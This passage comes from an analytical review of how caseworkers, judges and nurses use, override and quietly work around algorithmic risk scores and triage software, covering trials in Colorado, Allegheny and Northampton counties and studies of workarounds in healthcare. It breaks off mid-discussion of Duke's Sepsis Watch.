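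The change in the notes was small, though. When Grimon and Mills trained a model to predict from a discussion's topics whether the team had seen a score, its performance was 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Teams may also have mentioned siblings more often only because the screen listed a score for each child. And the data can't separate the effect of the particular score from the effect of a general reminder to consider the family's past.

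Still, the explanation partly reconciles this trial with the Douglas County transcripts, in which scores changed only two of 207 decisions. The Douglas teams reached a provisional decision before they opened the score. The teams in the Colorado trial opened it after someone had read the report aloud, then talked until they agreed unanimously. Seeing the score before the discussion lets a team use it to decide what to discuss, whereas a team that has already made a provisional decision can only keep or change it, and the transcripts suggest that it will nearly always keep it. A trial that varied only when teams saw the score would be a good test of this explanation.

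### What the score would have achieved alone

This shows that the score helped the staff, but not whether the staff improved on the score, because the trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone. State law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no record and the child's score is low.

Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened under a simple rule. They took the children whose scores had been hidden, ranked them by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30 percent, the same share that staff investigated. Then they worked out each child's harm as follows:

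- If the staff and the rule agreed, they used the harm that actually occurred.
- If staff had investigated but the rule would not have, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without a visit. This favours the rule.
- If staff had closed the report but the rule would have investigated, they reduced the child's harm by an assumed benefit.

For that last group, the estimate is

max(y − R, L)

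where y is the harm that occurred, R is the benefit of an investigation and L is the lowest possible value of the index, that of a child with no relevant hospital visits. If R is 0.3, a child with harm of 0.8 improves to 0.5, but a child who is already at the minimum can't improve at all.

Nobody knows the true value of R, so the analysis covers a range. For any R below 1 standard deviation (about twice the foster care gap), staff with the score did better than the score alone, even in this version that favors the score, but the difference could be due to chance. For larger values of R, the two did about equally well.

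Grimon and Mills conclude that humans and algorithms were complementary in this county. The estimates point that way, but they don't rule out that the score alone would have done just as well. The rule is also a fairly weak comparison, because it ranks children by their risk of removal, while the researchers judge it on hospital visits. A model trained on hospital visits might have done better. The researchers also tested a hypothetical rule that picks the children who later suffered the most harm. Assuming that investigations have large benefits, this rule did better than staff with the score, so there was room for improvement in principle.

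The trial gives some reason to doubt mandatory investigation for the highest-scoring children. Without the score, staff closed reports on high-scoring children who later came to considerable harm, and a mandate might have caught those cases. Once staff could see the score, the high-scoring children they chose not to investigate did about as well as the average child, so a mandate would mostly have added visits.

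### Trials in Northampton and Douglas counties

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that randomised whether supervisors received a risk score along with the usual case records. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with the score arranged more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. The county later received fewer new reports of maltreatment about the children whose scores supervisors had seen.

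Staff decisions there did move towards the score, at least for the highest-scoring cases. The difference from Colorado may be due to the stage at which staff used the score. The Colorado teams were deciding whether anyone should visit at all, and much depended on a new allegation that was not included in the model's data. Northampton's supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a family's long-term risk seems more relevant to that choice.

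The fall in later reports is encouraging but hard to interpret on its own. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported, so more placements could reduce reports even if some of the placements were unnecessary. Hospital records of the kind used in Colorado would help to show whether the fall reflects less harm to children.

A trial in Douglas County by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman found modest effects. As Grimon and Mills describe it, teams with the algorithm's score had slightly shorter discussions and somewhat different investigation rates, but the trial was too imprecise to detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which also assigned the score to teams by the day, so a family reported again could land in the other group. If half the teams had the score on any given day, only one in eight families with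 three reports would never have been exposed to it, which leaves a poor comparison group.

Results from ordinary use are also mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan cite work by Parker and colleagues in which risk tools were associated with more investigation of poorer families in some counties and smaller disparities in other counties of the same state. They also cite Eiermann, who compared 121 counties and found no clear effect on later maltreatment. Both studies concern tools that staff use after deciding to investigate. In the western county they studied, Haim and Vaithianathan found that when the score was available, teams sent slightly more of the families they screened in to a less intrusive form of assessment.

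Two of the three trials found benefits, through different mechanisms and on different measures. These results show that a score can be useful even when staff don't obey it, but they aren't enough to predict how much another county would benefit.

### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Two studies of the AFST seem to disagree about whether staff correct the tool or the tool corrects staff.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines the hypothetical tool behind the Carnegie Mellon team's "one third" disagreement rate. If that tool had made the decisions alone, Black children would have been investigated at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. When staff made the decisions with the tool's help, the gap was 9 points. Staff said they looked at the whole report and allowed for what they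 saw as the tool's limitations.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by an estimated 3.3 points.

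| Study | Comparison | Gap between Black and white children |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Tool alone (hypothetical) against staff with the tool | 20 points against 9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Staff before the tool against staff with the tool | 11 points, reduced by 3.3 |

Both can be right. Staff with the tool had a smaller gap than the tool would have had alone, and a smaller gap than staff had before it existed. Cheng and colleagues themselves found that the gap was somewhat smaller than under the earlier system. (The figures in the two rows don't line up exactly because one study counts children and the other counts reports.)

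Nobody designed the AFST to run without people, so Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the other comparison as purely theoretical. But finding out what human discretion contributes requires asking what would happen without it. A better objection is that the tool's gap, like the disagreement rate, depends on the cut-off, and a stricter automatic rule might have had a larger or smaller gap.

A gap in investigation rates may be fair if it reflects differences in the risks children face, so Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to compare children at similar risk. Before the tool was introduced, the gap was 6 points among reports with the same risk score. Among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment, it was between 8.8 and 10.5 points, so most of the gap remained. They found that the tool also reduced the gap on both measures.

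Most of the improvement came from high-risk reports, where the software usually makes investigation the default. This default could have narrowed the racial gap by raising investigation rates more for white children than for Black children. As a hypothetical example, if staff had been investigating 60 percent of high-scoring Black children and 50 percent of high-scoring white children, a default that raised the rates to 79 and 75 percent would shrink the gap from 10 points to 4. People who object to the county's surveillance of Black families might reasonably not count that as a success.

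The tool also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked this estimate using reports that the law requires to be investigated whatever their score. This allowed them to account for other changes over the same years, and the result was similar. They also found fewer mistakes of both kinds for Black and white children alike, though they defined a mistake by whether the child was later removed, a decision the child protection system itself makes. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were on the team that developed the AFST.

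Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's earlier evaluation for the county, which studied the first version of the system, was less favourable. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found smaller racial disparities in who was investigated but possibly larger ones in how accurate those decisions were.

The Colorado trial compared all three arrangements in one place. Grimon and Mills found that staff without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and that the difference largely disappeared when staff had the score. This finding rests on a small sample of 170 Black children. The smallest group in the main comparison had 23, so one decision would change its rate by about 4 percentage points. The score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did on their own, so staff and the score may each have reduced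 a different bias.

The estimated gaps in harm between groups also shrank by half or more, but these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant because of a software error.

### Nurses and emergency departments

Studies in emergency departments have much larger datasets than the child protection trials but weaker designs. The largest, by Taylor and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025), covers 174,648 visits at three sites. According to iatroX, a medical software vendor, triage identified 83.1 percent of patients who needed critical care when nurses had an AI tool, up from 78.8 percent. The median wait between arrival and the first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

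The share of critical patients whom triage missed fell from 21.2 to 16.9 percent, or by about a fifth. But nurses can catch more critical patients by rating more people as urgent, which makes the other urgent patients wait longer. One would also need to know how many patients without a critical illness were rated urgent to tell whether nurses judged patients more accurately or were just more cautious.

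Results also varied with how often nurses agreed with the tool. This variation doesn't reliably show whether overrides help or harm, because nurses choose how often to agree. Those who agree more may work different shifts, see more straightforward patients or already be better at triage. Some of Taylor's co-authors also have a commercial connection to this kind of software. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of a tool called TriageGO, lists three of them as staff of Danaher Diagnostics.

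At the Mount Sinai health system in New York, Nover and colleagues had nurses predict during triage whether each patient would be admitted to hospital, and compared their predictions with a model's. The medical reference service epocrates reports that nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and the model 85.4 percent. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve on the model alone.

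The accuracy figures make the nurses and the model look closer than they were. They imply that about one patient in five was admitted, so predicting that everybody would go home would have been right about 80 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 patients, the nurses would correctly predict about 127 of 196 admissions and wrongly predict admission for another 115 patients, while the model would correctly predict about 139 admissions and wrongly predict about 89.

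This counts against complementarity in predicting admissions. Taylor and colleagues' result suggests that nurses do better with a tool, but the Mount Sinai result suggests that adding nurses' predictions to a tool's doesn't improve them, so the tool could account for most of the performance in both. But the model may already include part of what a nurse contributes, because triage models typically use vital signs and the patient's main complaint, which a nurse often has to measure or write down. And if the nurses could answer only yes or no, the researchers would have given a hunch the same weight as a near certainty when they combined the predictions.

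The Mount Sinai study did not test overrides either. Nurses in the study made a prediction about every patient, whereas a nurse who can overrule a model might do so for only one patient in fifty. Those few overrides could improve decisions even if her predictions were worse than the model's on average.

### When discretion makes decisions worse

The best-known counterexample comes from judges' bail decisions. According to Cheng and colleagues' description of an earlier version of Albright's work, judges departed from algorithmic recommendations in ways that hurt Black defendants. Their decisions were more racially unequal than both the algorithm's recommendations and the decisions judges had made before the algorithm was introduced. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff with the tool had the smallest racial gap.

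In another bail study, published in 2025, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined whether judges' overrides made decisions more accurate. The overrides of about nine in ten judges did not, and most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden at random. The remaining tenth made more accurate decisions than the algorithm and were more likely to be using relevant information that it lacked.

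Human monitors may also step in at the wrong moments. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

Similarly, human–AI teams in general often do worse than the better of the two partners, though they usually beat the human alone, according to *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026). The main meta-analysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, found that on average the combination did worse than the better partner alone. So when a vendor shows that doctors do better with its software than without it, the doctors may still be making the software's answers worse.

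As models improve, they will outperform staff on more tasks. In a 2026 study in *Science*, a language model diagnosed patients from emergency records more accurately than physicians did. If everything relevant is in the record and the model interprets it better, a physician needs a good reason to overrule the model. But a comparison based on records favors the model, because at the bedside a physician can also examine the patient and ask further questions.

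### When overrides add value

The most important condition is that staff have relevant information that the model doesn't use. The Colorado tool almost guaranteed this because it left out the new report. Grimon and Mills suggest that restricting a model's inputs could be essential for complementarity, since it leaves staff with a clear advantage in one area. The trial can't establish that, because it didn't test a model with more inputs. Withholding useful data might give staff a real role but still make decisions worse overall.

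Staff also need to know *what* the model leaves out. Grimon and Mills make this point by citing Vaccaro and colleagues, who suggest that teams do better when people have more expertise than the algorithm in part of the task and know which part. At the end of the Colorado trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised a family's history and did not cover every kind of future risk. Allegheny's screeners had to guess what had raised a score, and some of their guesses were wrong.

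Overrides can also be right because, as in Allegheny, the model doesn't predict exactly what staff have to decide. The Colorado county can't investigate a family if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal standard for abuse or neglect, so staff can be right to override even an accurate high score. Staff may also consider whether another visit would do any good. Of the Colorado children with the highest score, 30 percent had already had an investigation within the past year, and a further one might achieve little even though the danger was real. A model trained only to predict risk doesn't estimate how much a visit would help.

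This is another reason not to grade overrides by checking them against the predicted outcome. The Colorado researchers avoided this by comparing what happened to children in two randomly assigned groups. The comparison reflects both the benefits of good overrides and the harm from bad ones, so the researchers didn't have to label each override as good or bad.

Working in teams may help too. In Colorado, the whole team had to agree to overrule a high score. Grimon and Mills found larger gains in equity on some measures when bigger teams used the score, but no reliable difference in how much harm the teams prevented. Managers did not assign team sizes at random, so the bigger teams may have differed in other ways.

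## What workarounds do staff use?

Systems usually record when staff override them. Staff can also get a different result less openly by changing what they enter, using the score for their own purposes, or taking the case outside the system. These workarounds often leave nothing unusual in the records that managers check later.

| Where staff act | What they do | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
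| Inputs | Reword a question, pick an answer for the result it gives, enter data early or late | An ordinary case in which staff accepted the result |
| Output | Open a score only because the procedure requires it, or quote it only when it helps | Normal use |
| Route | Leave the software early, keep a separate list, phone a colleague | An unfinished entry, or nothing |

### Changing the inputs

The most detailed account of altered inputs is *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023). It reports a two-year study of a private, non-profit child welfare agency in Wisconsin that takes over cases once the state has confirmed abuse or neglect. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

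The state required the agency to use CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a 104-item questionnaire about a foster child. Its designers meant it to help the adults around a child share information and plan care. Policymakers later added an algorithm that uses the answers to determine what mental health services the child should get, what level of foster home the child needs, from 1 to 5, and how much the state pays the foster parents. Caseworkers fill in the questionnaire with information from the foster parents within 30 days of a new placement, and again every six months. Both caseworkers and foster parents know that rating a child's outbursts as severe may raise the foster parents' pay.

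Staff changed the answers for several reasons, some much easier to defend than others:

- **Needs they could see coming.** The questionnaire covers only the past 30 days. One consultant described a child who became seriously ill with depression every holiday season, so that a foster parent had to give up work to provide care. Staff raised the scores in advance.
- **Keeping a placement going.** Good foster homes were scarce and the basic payment was low, so caseworkers exaggerated needs to keep foster parents from giving up. The payment also fell as a child improved, which meant that foster parents could lose money by doing the job well.
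- **Pressure from foster parents.** A supervisor said that people who had received $1,500 for one child came to see that as their standard rate, and pressed case managers to score the next child high enough to match it.
- **A lack of places.** The algorithm might recommend a residential centre that was full. Staff then changed the scores to fit a group home or foster home with room, even if it was badly equipped to look after the child.

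Saxena and Guha did not count how many questionnaires staff altered, and only two of their 20 interviewees were case managers, the frontline workers who deal directly with families. The agency's data specialists described several cases in which the payment kept rising, although policymakers had expected better care to bring it down. The specialists blamed inflated scores, but a payment can also rise because a child is getting worse.

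The same agency used a second tool, 7ei, and Saxena and Guha report no such manipulation of it. Teams used it to score each case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships, and to follow changes over time. Saxena and Guha think staff took to 7ei because it matched how they had learned to practise. That may be right, but staff also had much less to gain from entering a false score, because 7ei didn't set anyone's pay or choose a child's placement. The agency had also chosen 7ei itself and backed it with training and regular meetings, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered most.

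Staff also alter inputs for reasons other than money, such as getting software to agree with their own judgement. In England, nurses on the telephone advice line NHS Direct used software that asked set questions and recommended anything from self-care to an emergency ambulance. *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* (O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues, 2004) reports interviews conducted in 2000 with 24 of these nurses at 12 of the service's 17 sites. As the nurses got to know the software, they learned which guideline to open and which path to take through it to get a recommendation that matched their own. One nurse spoke of "somehow making the guideline work for you".

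Some sites did not allow nurses to lower the software's recommendation. A nurse there who thought a caller's chest pain was indigestion could still avoid sending an unnecessary ambulance by opening a different guideline at the start, and the record would then show no disagreement between her and the software.

Much of what looks like steering is good questioning, though. One nurse described callers who reported chest pain and then, when pressed, mentioned that they had eaten a banana and lain down. A nurse who then records indigestion has given the software better information than the caller first gave her. She is steering only if she picks an answer for the result it will produce and would have entered something else had she not known that result. An outsider can rarely tell which she did, and she may not be sure herself. O'Cathain and colleagues found that experienced nurses had absorbed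 the software's questions so thoroughly that they treated them as their own knowledge.

These are nurses' own accounts of systems that the service replaced in 2001, but later researchers watched call handlers do similar things with newer software. For *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (2013), Pope, Halford and colleagues observed three services for nearly 500 hours between 2008 and 2010. The software was designed for people with no clinical training and allowed them some flexibility in phrasing its questions. Managers could have used their extensive call-auditing system to police the wording, but in practice they let call handlers adapt the questions and draw on what they knew. When one service began using the software at a hospital reception desk, staff could judge how much a patient was bleeding by looking, without asking the question on the screen.

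Call handlers often have to work around the software because it needs answers that fit its categories, and callers don't talk that way. A study of recorded emergency calls, *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, found that questions asking callers to choose between fixed alternatives caused particular trouble. Call handlers subtly changed the script to reach an outcome. For *The work, workforce, technology and organisational implications* (2014), Turnbull, Pope and colleagues observed five sites of NHS 111, the national urgent care line, for 356 hours. They report that staff often developed workarounds to "make the technology work", and that many thought the software too cautious. *Risk work in NHS 111* (2017), which draws on the same fieldwork, adds that the responsibility sometimes made call handlers anxious.

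Altering a client's answers harms other people more directly when the system ranks clients for a fixed number of places. Many American communities have ranked homeless people for housing using the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that gives points for clients' own answers about matters such as their health and how long they have been homeless. A client may deny a drug problem to a stranger and admit it a month later to a caseworker they trust. A caseworker can therefore raise a score honestly by explaining a question or repeating the interview later. A caseworker can also raise it dishonestly by hinting at which answers earn points, and the completed form could look the same.

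In Wisconsin, an agency's budget bore most of the cost of an inflated score. But when a caseworker coaches a client past the cut-off for housing, the person pushed below it is harmed, as in Moon and Guha's model.

### Using the score for something else

Staff can use an algorithm's output in a way its designers did not intend without changing the inputs. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a workshop in Denmark with 35 to 40 caseworkers, about ten of whom had worked in job centres. The caseworkers voted on whether an algorithm should make, advise on or have no part in four decisions about a fictional jobseeker, a 40-year-old with two children, arthritis and early signs of depression.

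| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move to a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Nobody voted to keep the algorithm out of the first decision, and the reasons were partly tactical. A job centre has to pay doctors for medical records, and a manager has to approve the expense. Caseworkers thought a recommendation from an algorithm would strengthen their request for approval. They also wanted to cite it to jobseekers, who might accept an internship more readily if told that most people in their situation had benefited from one.

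One caseworker imagined a system like Clippy, the paperclip that used to offer advice in Microsoft Office. It could point out, for example, that a client had failed to complete any of nine internships. He did not want the system to archive its advice, because the judgement was still his to make. This is a reasonable view of professional responsibility, but keeping no record would let caseworkers cite the advice only when it helps them.

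A manager should give less weight to a score that she sees only when it supports the request. Suppose a caseworker makes ten requests and the score supports six. If he mentions the score only in those six, the manager may think it always supports his requests, when it didn't support the other four. She could correct for this by asking for the score every time, or by treating his silence as a sign that the score didn't support the request.

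These caseworkers voted on AI support they had only imagined, so their votes are weak evidence of what they would do with a real system. Flügge and colleagues also interviewed job centre staff and found that even the decision about medical records was more complicated than the votes suggested, because a jobseeker may take a request for them as a sign of distrust. Denmark already had an algorithm that predicted long-term unemployment, but caseworkers struggled to understand it, and they would find it hard to persuade a manager with a prediction that neither of them understood.

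The NHS Direct nurses valued the software they used every day partly because it justified and documented their advice. One called it a safety net for both the patient and herself. Another said that staff had to go through the guidelines or get their "knuckles rapped". So the software could protect a nurse even when she had already made up her mind, as long as the file showed that she had used it. The same may be true wherever staff have to open a score before they can close a case, as in Allegheny County, where they aren't required to pay attention to the score.

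### Taking another route

Pope and colleagues observed an out-of-hours family doctor service that used to give most callers the doctor's appointment they wanted. Its new software was supposed to send some of them elsewhere. One call handler described following the software's questions until it recommended visiting a pharmacy within three days. If the caller insisted on seeing someone, the call handler used the "early exit" function to book an appointment.

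Staff also left the software for other reasons. Managers at the same service thought it wrong to put dying patients through a long list of questions, since a doctor would visit them quickly anyway and repeat the questions. At another service, the software recommended an ambulance within 19 minutes, but the caller refused it. The call handler spoke to a clinical supervisor, left the software early and booked the caller into a primary care centre that evening.

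Counting early exits would group together the caller who refused an ambulance and the caller who refused a pharmacist. In the first case, the call handler dealt with a problem the software could not resolve, with a clinician's help. In the second, the call handler gave away an appointment that the software was meant to ration. That may have been the right decision for the caller, but it left one fewer appointment for everyone else. An exception that managers openly approve, as they did for dying patients, is more a rule that nobody has added to the software than a workaround.

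In other workarounds, staff keep using the official system but do the real work outside it. In 2017, Allegheny's screeners sorted reports into informal piles before running the AFST. Nurses in two Australian hospitals printed electronic medication records, worked from the paper and signed the entries on screen before or afterwards. When the software would not let them change the time of a daily medicine, they got a doctor to enter a new order for an immediate dose. The record then showed the doctor's order but not the nurse's attempt to get round a timing rule.

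A family doctor can also bypass a referral system by phoning a consultant, so that the patient doesn't have to wait their turn, but only if the doctor knows whom to phone.

### How nurses justify workarounds

*I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025), the study of the Australian nurses, has unusually good evidence on what people think and feel when they break a procedure. The nurses' system managed medication and did not rank patients, so the study can't show how often staff work around a triage score. But like many staff who use triage scores, the nurses had too little time to follow the official procedure.

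The researchers observed 91 shifts, held 46 interviews and ran seven focus groups across six wards in two hospitals. The fieldwork probably began around 2010, judging by the study's ethics approval number, so the software has probably changed a good deal. Before observing, the researchers mapped how each hospital expected nurses to give medicines, which let them spot departures that nurses might not think to mention.

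A nurse was supposed to wheel a computer to the bedside, check the patient's identity, give that patient's medicines and sign for them immediately. Nurses instead left the computer in the corridor and memorised the order, or prepared medicines for several patients together and wrote bed numbers on alcohol wipes to keep the medicines apart. Some medicines required two nurses at the bedside, but the second nurse sometimes signed without going there.

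One workaround often led to another. Nurses left the computer outside an infectious patient's room so that it wouldn't carry bacteria around the ward. They then had no record to check at the bedside, so they wrote the names of medicines on paper or had a colleague read out the details from the door. Each step made sense given the one before, but a nurse could end up relying on a handwritten note for a check that the computer was meant to perform.

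Nurses justified these workarounds mainly by patients' needs. One argued that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous medicine, patients would die waiting for the rest of their treatment, but she said a second nurse always came for the more complex or dangerous drugs. Others saw workarounds as a mark of expertise, or took it as a sign of respect when a colleague trusted them enough not to watch.

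Many were also uneasy about workarounds, lowering their voices and using words like "naughty" and "dodgy". They believed that managers quietly expected them to break some rules but would not defend them if something went wrong. One nurse told an interviewer that she never used workarounds, although the researchers had seen her use them. She later agreed in a group discussion that they were a normal part of the job. Studies that rely on interviews alone will therefore probably miss some workarounds.

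The way the software displayed lateness seems to have added to the pressure. At one hospital, an alert for overdue medicine appeared beside the patient's name, where colleagues could see it and work out which nurse was responsible. Nurses there described feeling that they had failed. At the other, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and nurses mostly treated it as a reminder. Nurses at the second hospital also shared patients as a team, which may explain some of the difference. Nurses could clear an alert by marking the medicine as "delayed", but this did not get the medicine to the patient any sooner.

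### How altered inputs affect the data

Institutions use their records to check whether a system works and to build the next version. If staff have been altering the inputs, the records can make a poor system look good. A hypothetical telephone service shows how:

1. Nurses take 1,000 calls. If they entered every answer literally, the software would give the wrong recommendation in 150 of them.
2. The nurses recognise 120 of these calls and choose a guideline or an answer that leads to the right recommendation.
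3. The database stores the answers they chose and the recommendation that followed. Nothing distinguishes these 120 calls from the rest.
4. An analyst later compares the recommendations with what the patients turned out to need, and finds that the software was right 97 percent of the time.
5. The service decides that software this good doesn't need experienced nurses, and hires people who enter the answers literally. The error rate rises from 3 percent to 15 percent.

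The analyst has measured the combined performance of the nurses and the software and credited it all to the software. Checking the override log would not separate their contributions, because the nurses had no need to override anything. Comparing recommendations with real outcomes would not separate them either, although that is normally the best test of a model.

If developers train a new model on these records, it will learn from the answers nurses chose and may work well as long as nurses keep choosing them in the same way. Fixing the software can also cause errors if staff keep using their old workarounds. For example, if Wisconsin updated CANS to account for a child's seasonal depression but caseworkers kept adding points for it, the system would count the same need twice.

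Drift is a different problem, in which the same score gradually comes to mean something else. Suppose that children who score 20 or more qualify for extra support, and there is enough money for 100 of them. Caseworkers start adding 3 points, too many children qualify, and the agency raises the cut-off to 23. If every caseworker adds exactly 3 points, the same 100 children qualify as before. If only some do, a child with an honest score of 21 can lose out to a child whose caseworker raised a 20 to 23, which gives the honest caseworkers a good reason to start adding points too.

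Uneven inflation also makes a score less useful for prediction. Let x be a child's real need and b the points that a caseworker adds, so that the database stores x + b. If b is unrelated to the child's need or to what happens later, a simple regression on the stored score will shrink the weight it gives to that score by the factor

Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(b))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If real need has a standard deviation of 10 points and the additions have one of 5, the factor is 100/125, or 0.8. The model gives the score a fifth less weight than real need deserves. If everyone adds the same number of points, the weight does not change, but a model trained on older, uninflated scores will overestimate every child's risk.

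Some alterations could make predictions more accurate. A caseworker who raises a child's score before the holidays is adding something she knows that the questionnaire doesn't cover. In that case b is related to what happens later, and the edited score may predict a crisis better than the unedited one. An analyst who treats every edit as an error would lose that information.

The people who fill in the form may also be biased in different directions. Saxena and Guha cite a 2004 study in which therapists recorded more mental health needs on CANS than caseworkers did. Therapists are trained to notice such needs, but they also earn money by treating them. A caseworker who records a need, by contrast, has to find someone to treat it. A model trained on both sets of forms could partly be predicting whether a therapist or a caseworker filled them in.

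Altered inputs can mislead managers even if nobody trains a model on them. When staff change a child's scores to fit the only home available, the data will understate how many children need a residential centre, and the state will have less reason to open one. If caseworkers keep scores high to protect a foster parent's income, a therapy that is helping the child will seem not to work. Saxena and Guha found that exaggerated scores sent children to therapy they did not need, and a later analyst might well take those appointments as proof that the children needed it.

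Recorded times can also be unreliable. Some Australian nurses gave medicines early but signed for them at the scheduled time, so the database showed the doses as given on time. Staff who supported the software told Debono and colleagues that they could see what it had recorded but had to guess what had happened on the ward.

### Breach or repair?

Bianchi and Ghirotto (2021), in *Nurses’ perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice*, define a workaround as a violation of procedures that may prevent harm. Saxena and Guha prefer to call much of this behaviour repair work, the extra labour staff put in to make a badly fitting system serve their clients. The program director at the agency they studied rejected the word "gaming", saying that interpreting contradictory policy was the job of people like her.

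The case for treating workarounds as breaches is strongest when the harm is rare, because staff then can't judge the risk well from their own experience. Suppose a shortcut in checking patients' identities causes a serious error once in every 5,000 uses. A nurse who takes it 450 times a year will cause an error about every eleven years, and could reasonably conclude that it is safe. A hospital with 300 nurses like her will have 27 serious errors a year, even if none of them is careless.

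But the official procedure does not always prevent the harm, as that argument assumes it does. Debono and colleagues cite research suggesting that a second nurse's check at the bedside adds little safety unless the two nurses check independently. If so, nurses who skip it save time at almost no risk, and the hospital would do better to drop the rule. Some systems also barely function without improvisation. Pope and colleagues concluded that the call handlers' discretion helped make the triage software work, and possibly kept some of them from quitting.

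Repair also has drawbacks. Ruckenstein's *The Darker Qualities of Repair* draws on four workshops held in 2023 with doctors who used Apotti, a patient records platform in the Helsinki region that also did not rank patients. The share of physicians who thought information systems improved the quality of care had fallen from 44 percent before Apotti to less than 10 percent afterwards. Ruckenstein argues that constant small fixes took time from patients and could hide the organisation's problems. Managers had described the difficulties as temporary, which is easier to believe when doctors quietly cope with a bad system.

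The same workaround can help and do harm. The caseworker who raises a child's score before the holidays gets the child the right support, but also hides a flaw in the questionnaire from the only people who could fix it. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and Travaglia, 2013), a review of the evidence, found that workarounds could be essential to care and could also put patients at serious risk. A 2020 study by Tucker and colleagues, which the 2025 article cites, linked workarounds that dealt with a failure in the hospital's operations to better results for patients, and those that avoided a required process to worse ones.

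It should be possible to find out which description fits better in a given case. For CANS, an agency could ask assessors who have no stake in the payment to score a random sample of children again, and then follow the children for six months. If the caseworkers' edited scores predict crises and broken placements better than the independent ones, the edits contain real knowledge. If they predict no better, and an unusual number of them fall just above the points at which payments rise, money is the likelier explanation. (The second sign isn't enough alone, since a caseworker with a genuine reason to raise a score would also aim for the next payment level.)

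Another test is to remove the obstacle, for example by paying foster parents a decent fixed rate for a few months or putting an extra nurse on the medication round. Staff who were compensating for low foster pay or a lack of time should then mostly return to the official procedure. If they don't, the workaround has become a habit or was serving another purpose.

Secrecy is much less informative, because fear of punishment can make staff hide a workaround that helps the patient. When a medication order had expired and no doctor was available, the Australian nurses felt torn between giving the medicine for the patient's sake and protecting themselves from recriminations. When the number of places is fixed, an evaluation has to follow the people further down the list as well as the client in front of the worker. An agency that looked only at coached clients would see that housing had made them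 better off, but would miss the people who lost a place to them.

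## Who knows the workarounds, and who depends on those people?

A caseworker must know how the scoring works to coach a client past a cut-off. Manuals seldom explain the scoring, and staff have good reason not to write down what they know, because many workarounds break a rule. So the knowledge passes by word of mouth and stays with people who have had a chance to pick it up.

Some staff learn workarounds from long experience, like the NHS Direct nurses who knew which guideline would lead to which recommendation. Others learn them because they watch the software all day and see hundreds of odd cases, while their colleagues see a few. Some workarounds also require contacts. The Australian nurses who wanted to give an immediate dose needed a doctor who would enter the order. Colleagues benefit from what these people know only if they are willing to be interrupted, and whoever answers patiently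 will probably get the next question as well.

A broker is someone who interprets a system for colleagues or uses it on their behalf. Relying on brokers probably makes colleagues more dependent on them, because each question gives the broker more practice with unusual cases, while the colleague who asked gets an answer without learning how to find it.

### The nurses at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina put a nurse between its new sepsis software, Sepsis Watch, and the emergency doctors because automatic alerts had failed there. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, report that an earlier pop-up alert had appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86 percent of the alerts.

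Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Every hour, its machine-learning model estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. An iPad app shows the patients as coloured cards: black for those who already meet the criteria for sepsis, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. A nurse from the hospital's rapid-response team, which gives extra help with patients whose condition is causing concern, watches the cards from another part of the building. Under the original instructions, the nurse had to phone the senior emergency physician about every black or red card. The nurse is not allowed to diagnose or treat patients. If the physician agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse checks that the treatment is completed, which takes dozens of steps over six hours.

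A card turns red at a score of 60 percent, but only about 20 percent of patients flagged at that threshold turned out to have sepsis, so the score is evidently not a literal probability. A nurse who simply read out the red cards would have given a false alarm about four times in five, to a busy senior doctor who had often never met her. Nurses do not normally phone such doctors to suggest a diagnosis, and Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* quotes one who remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?"

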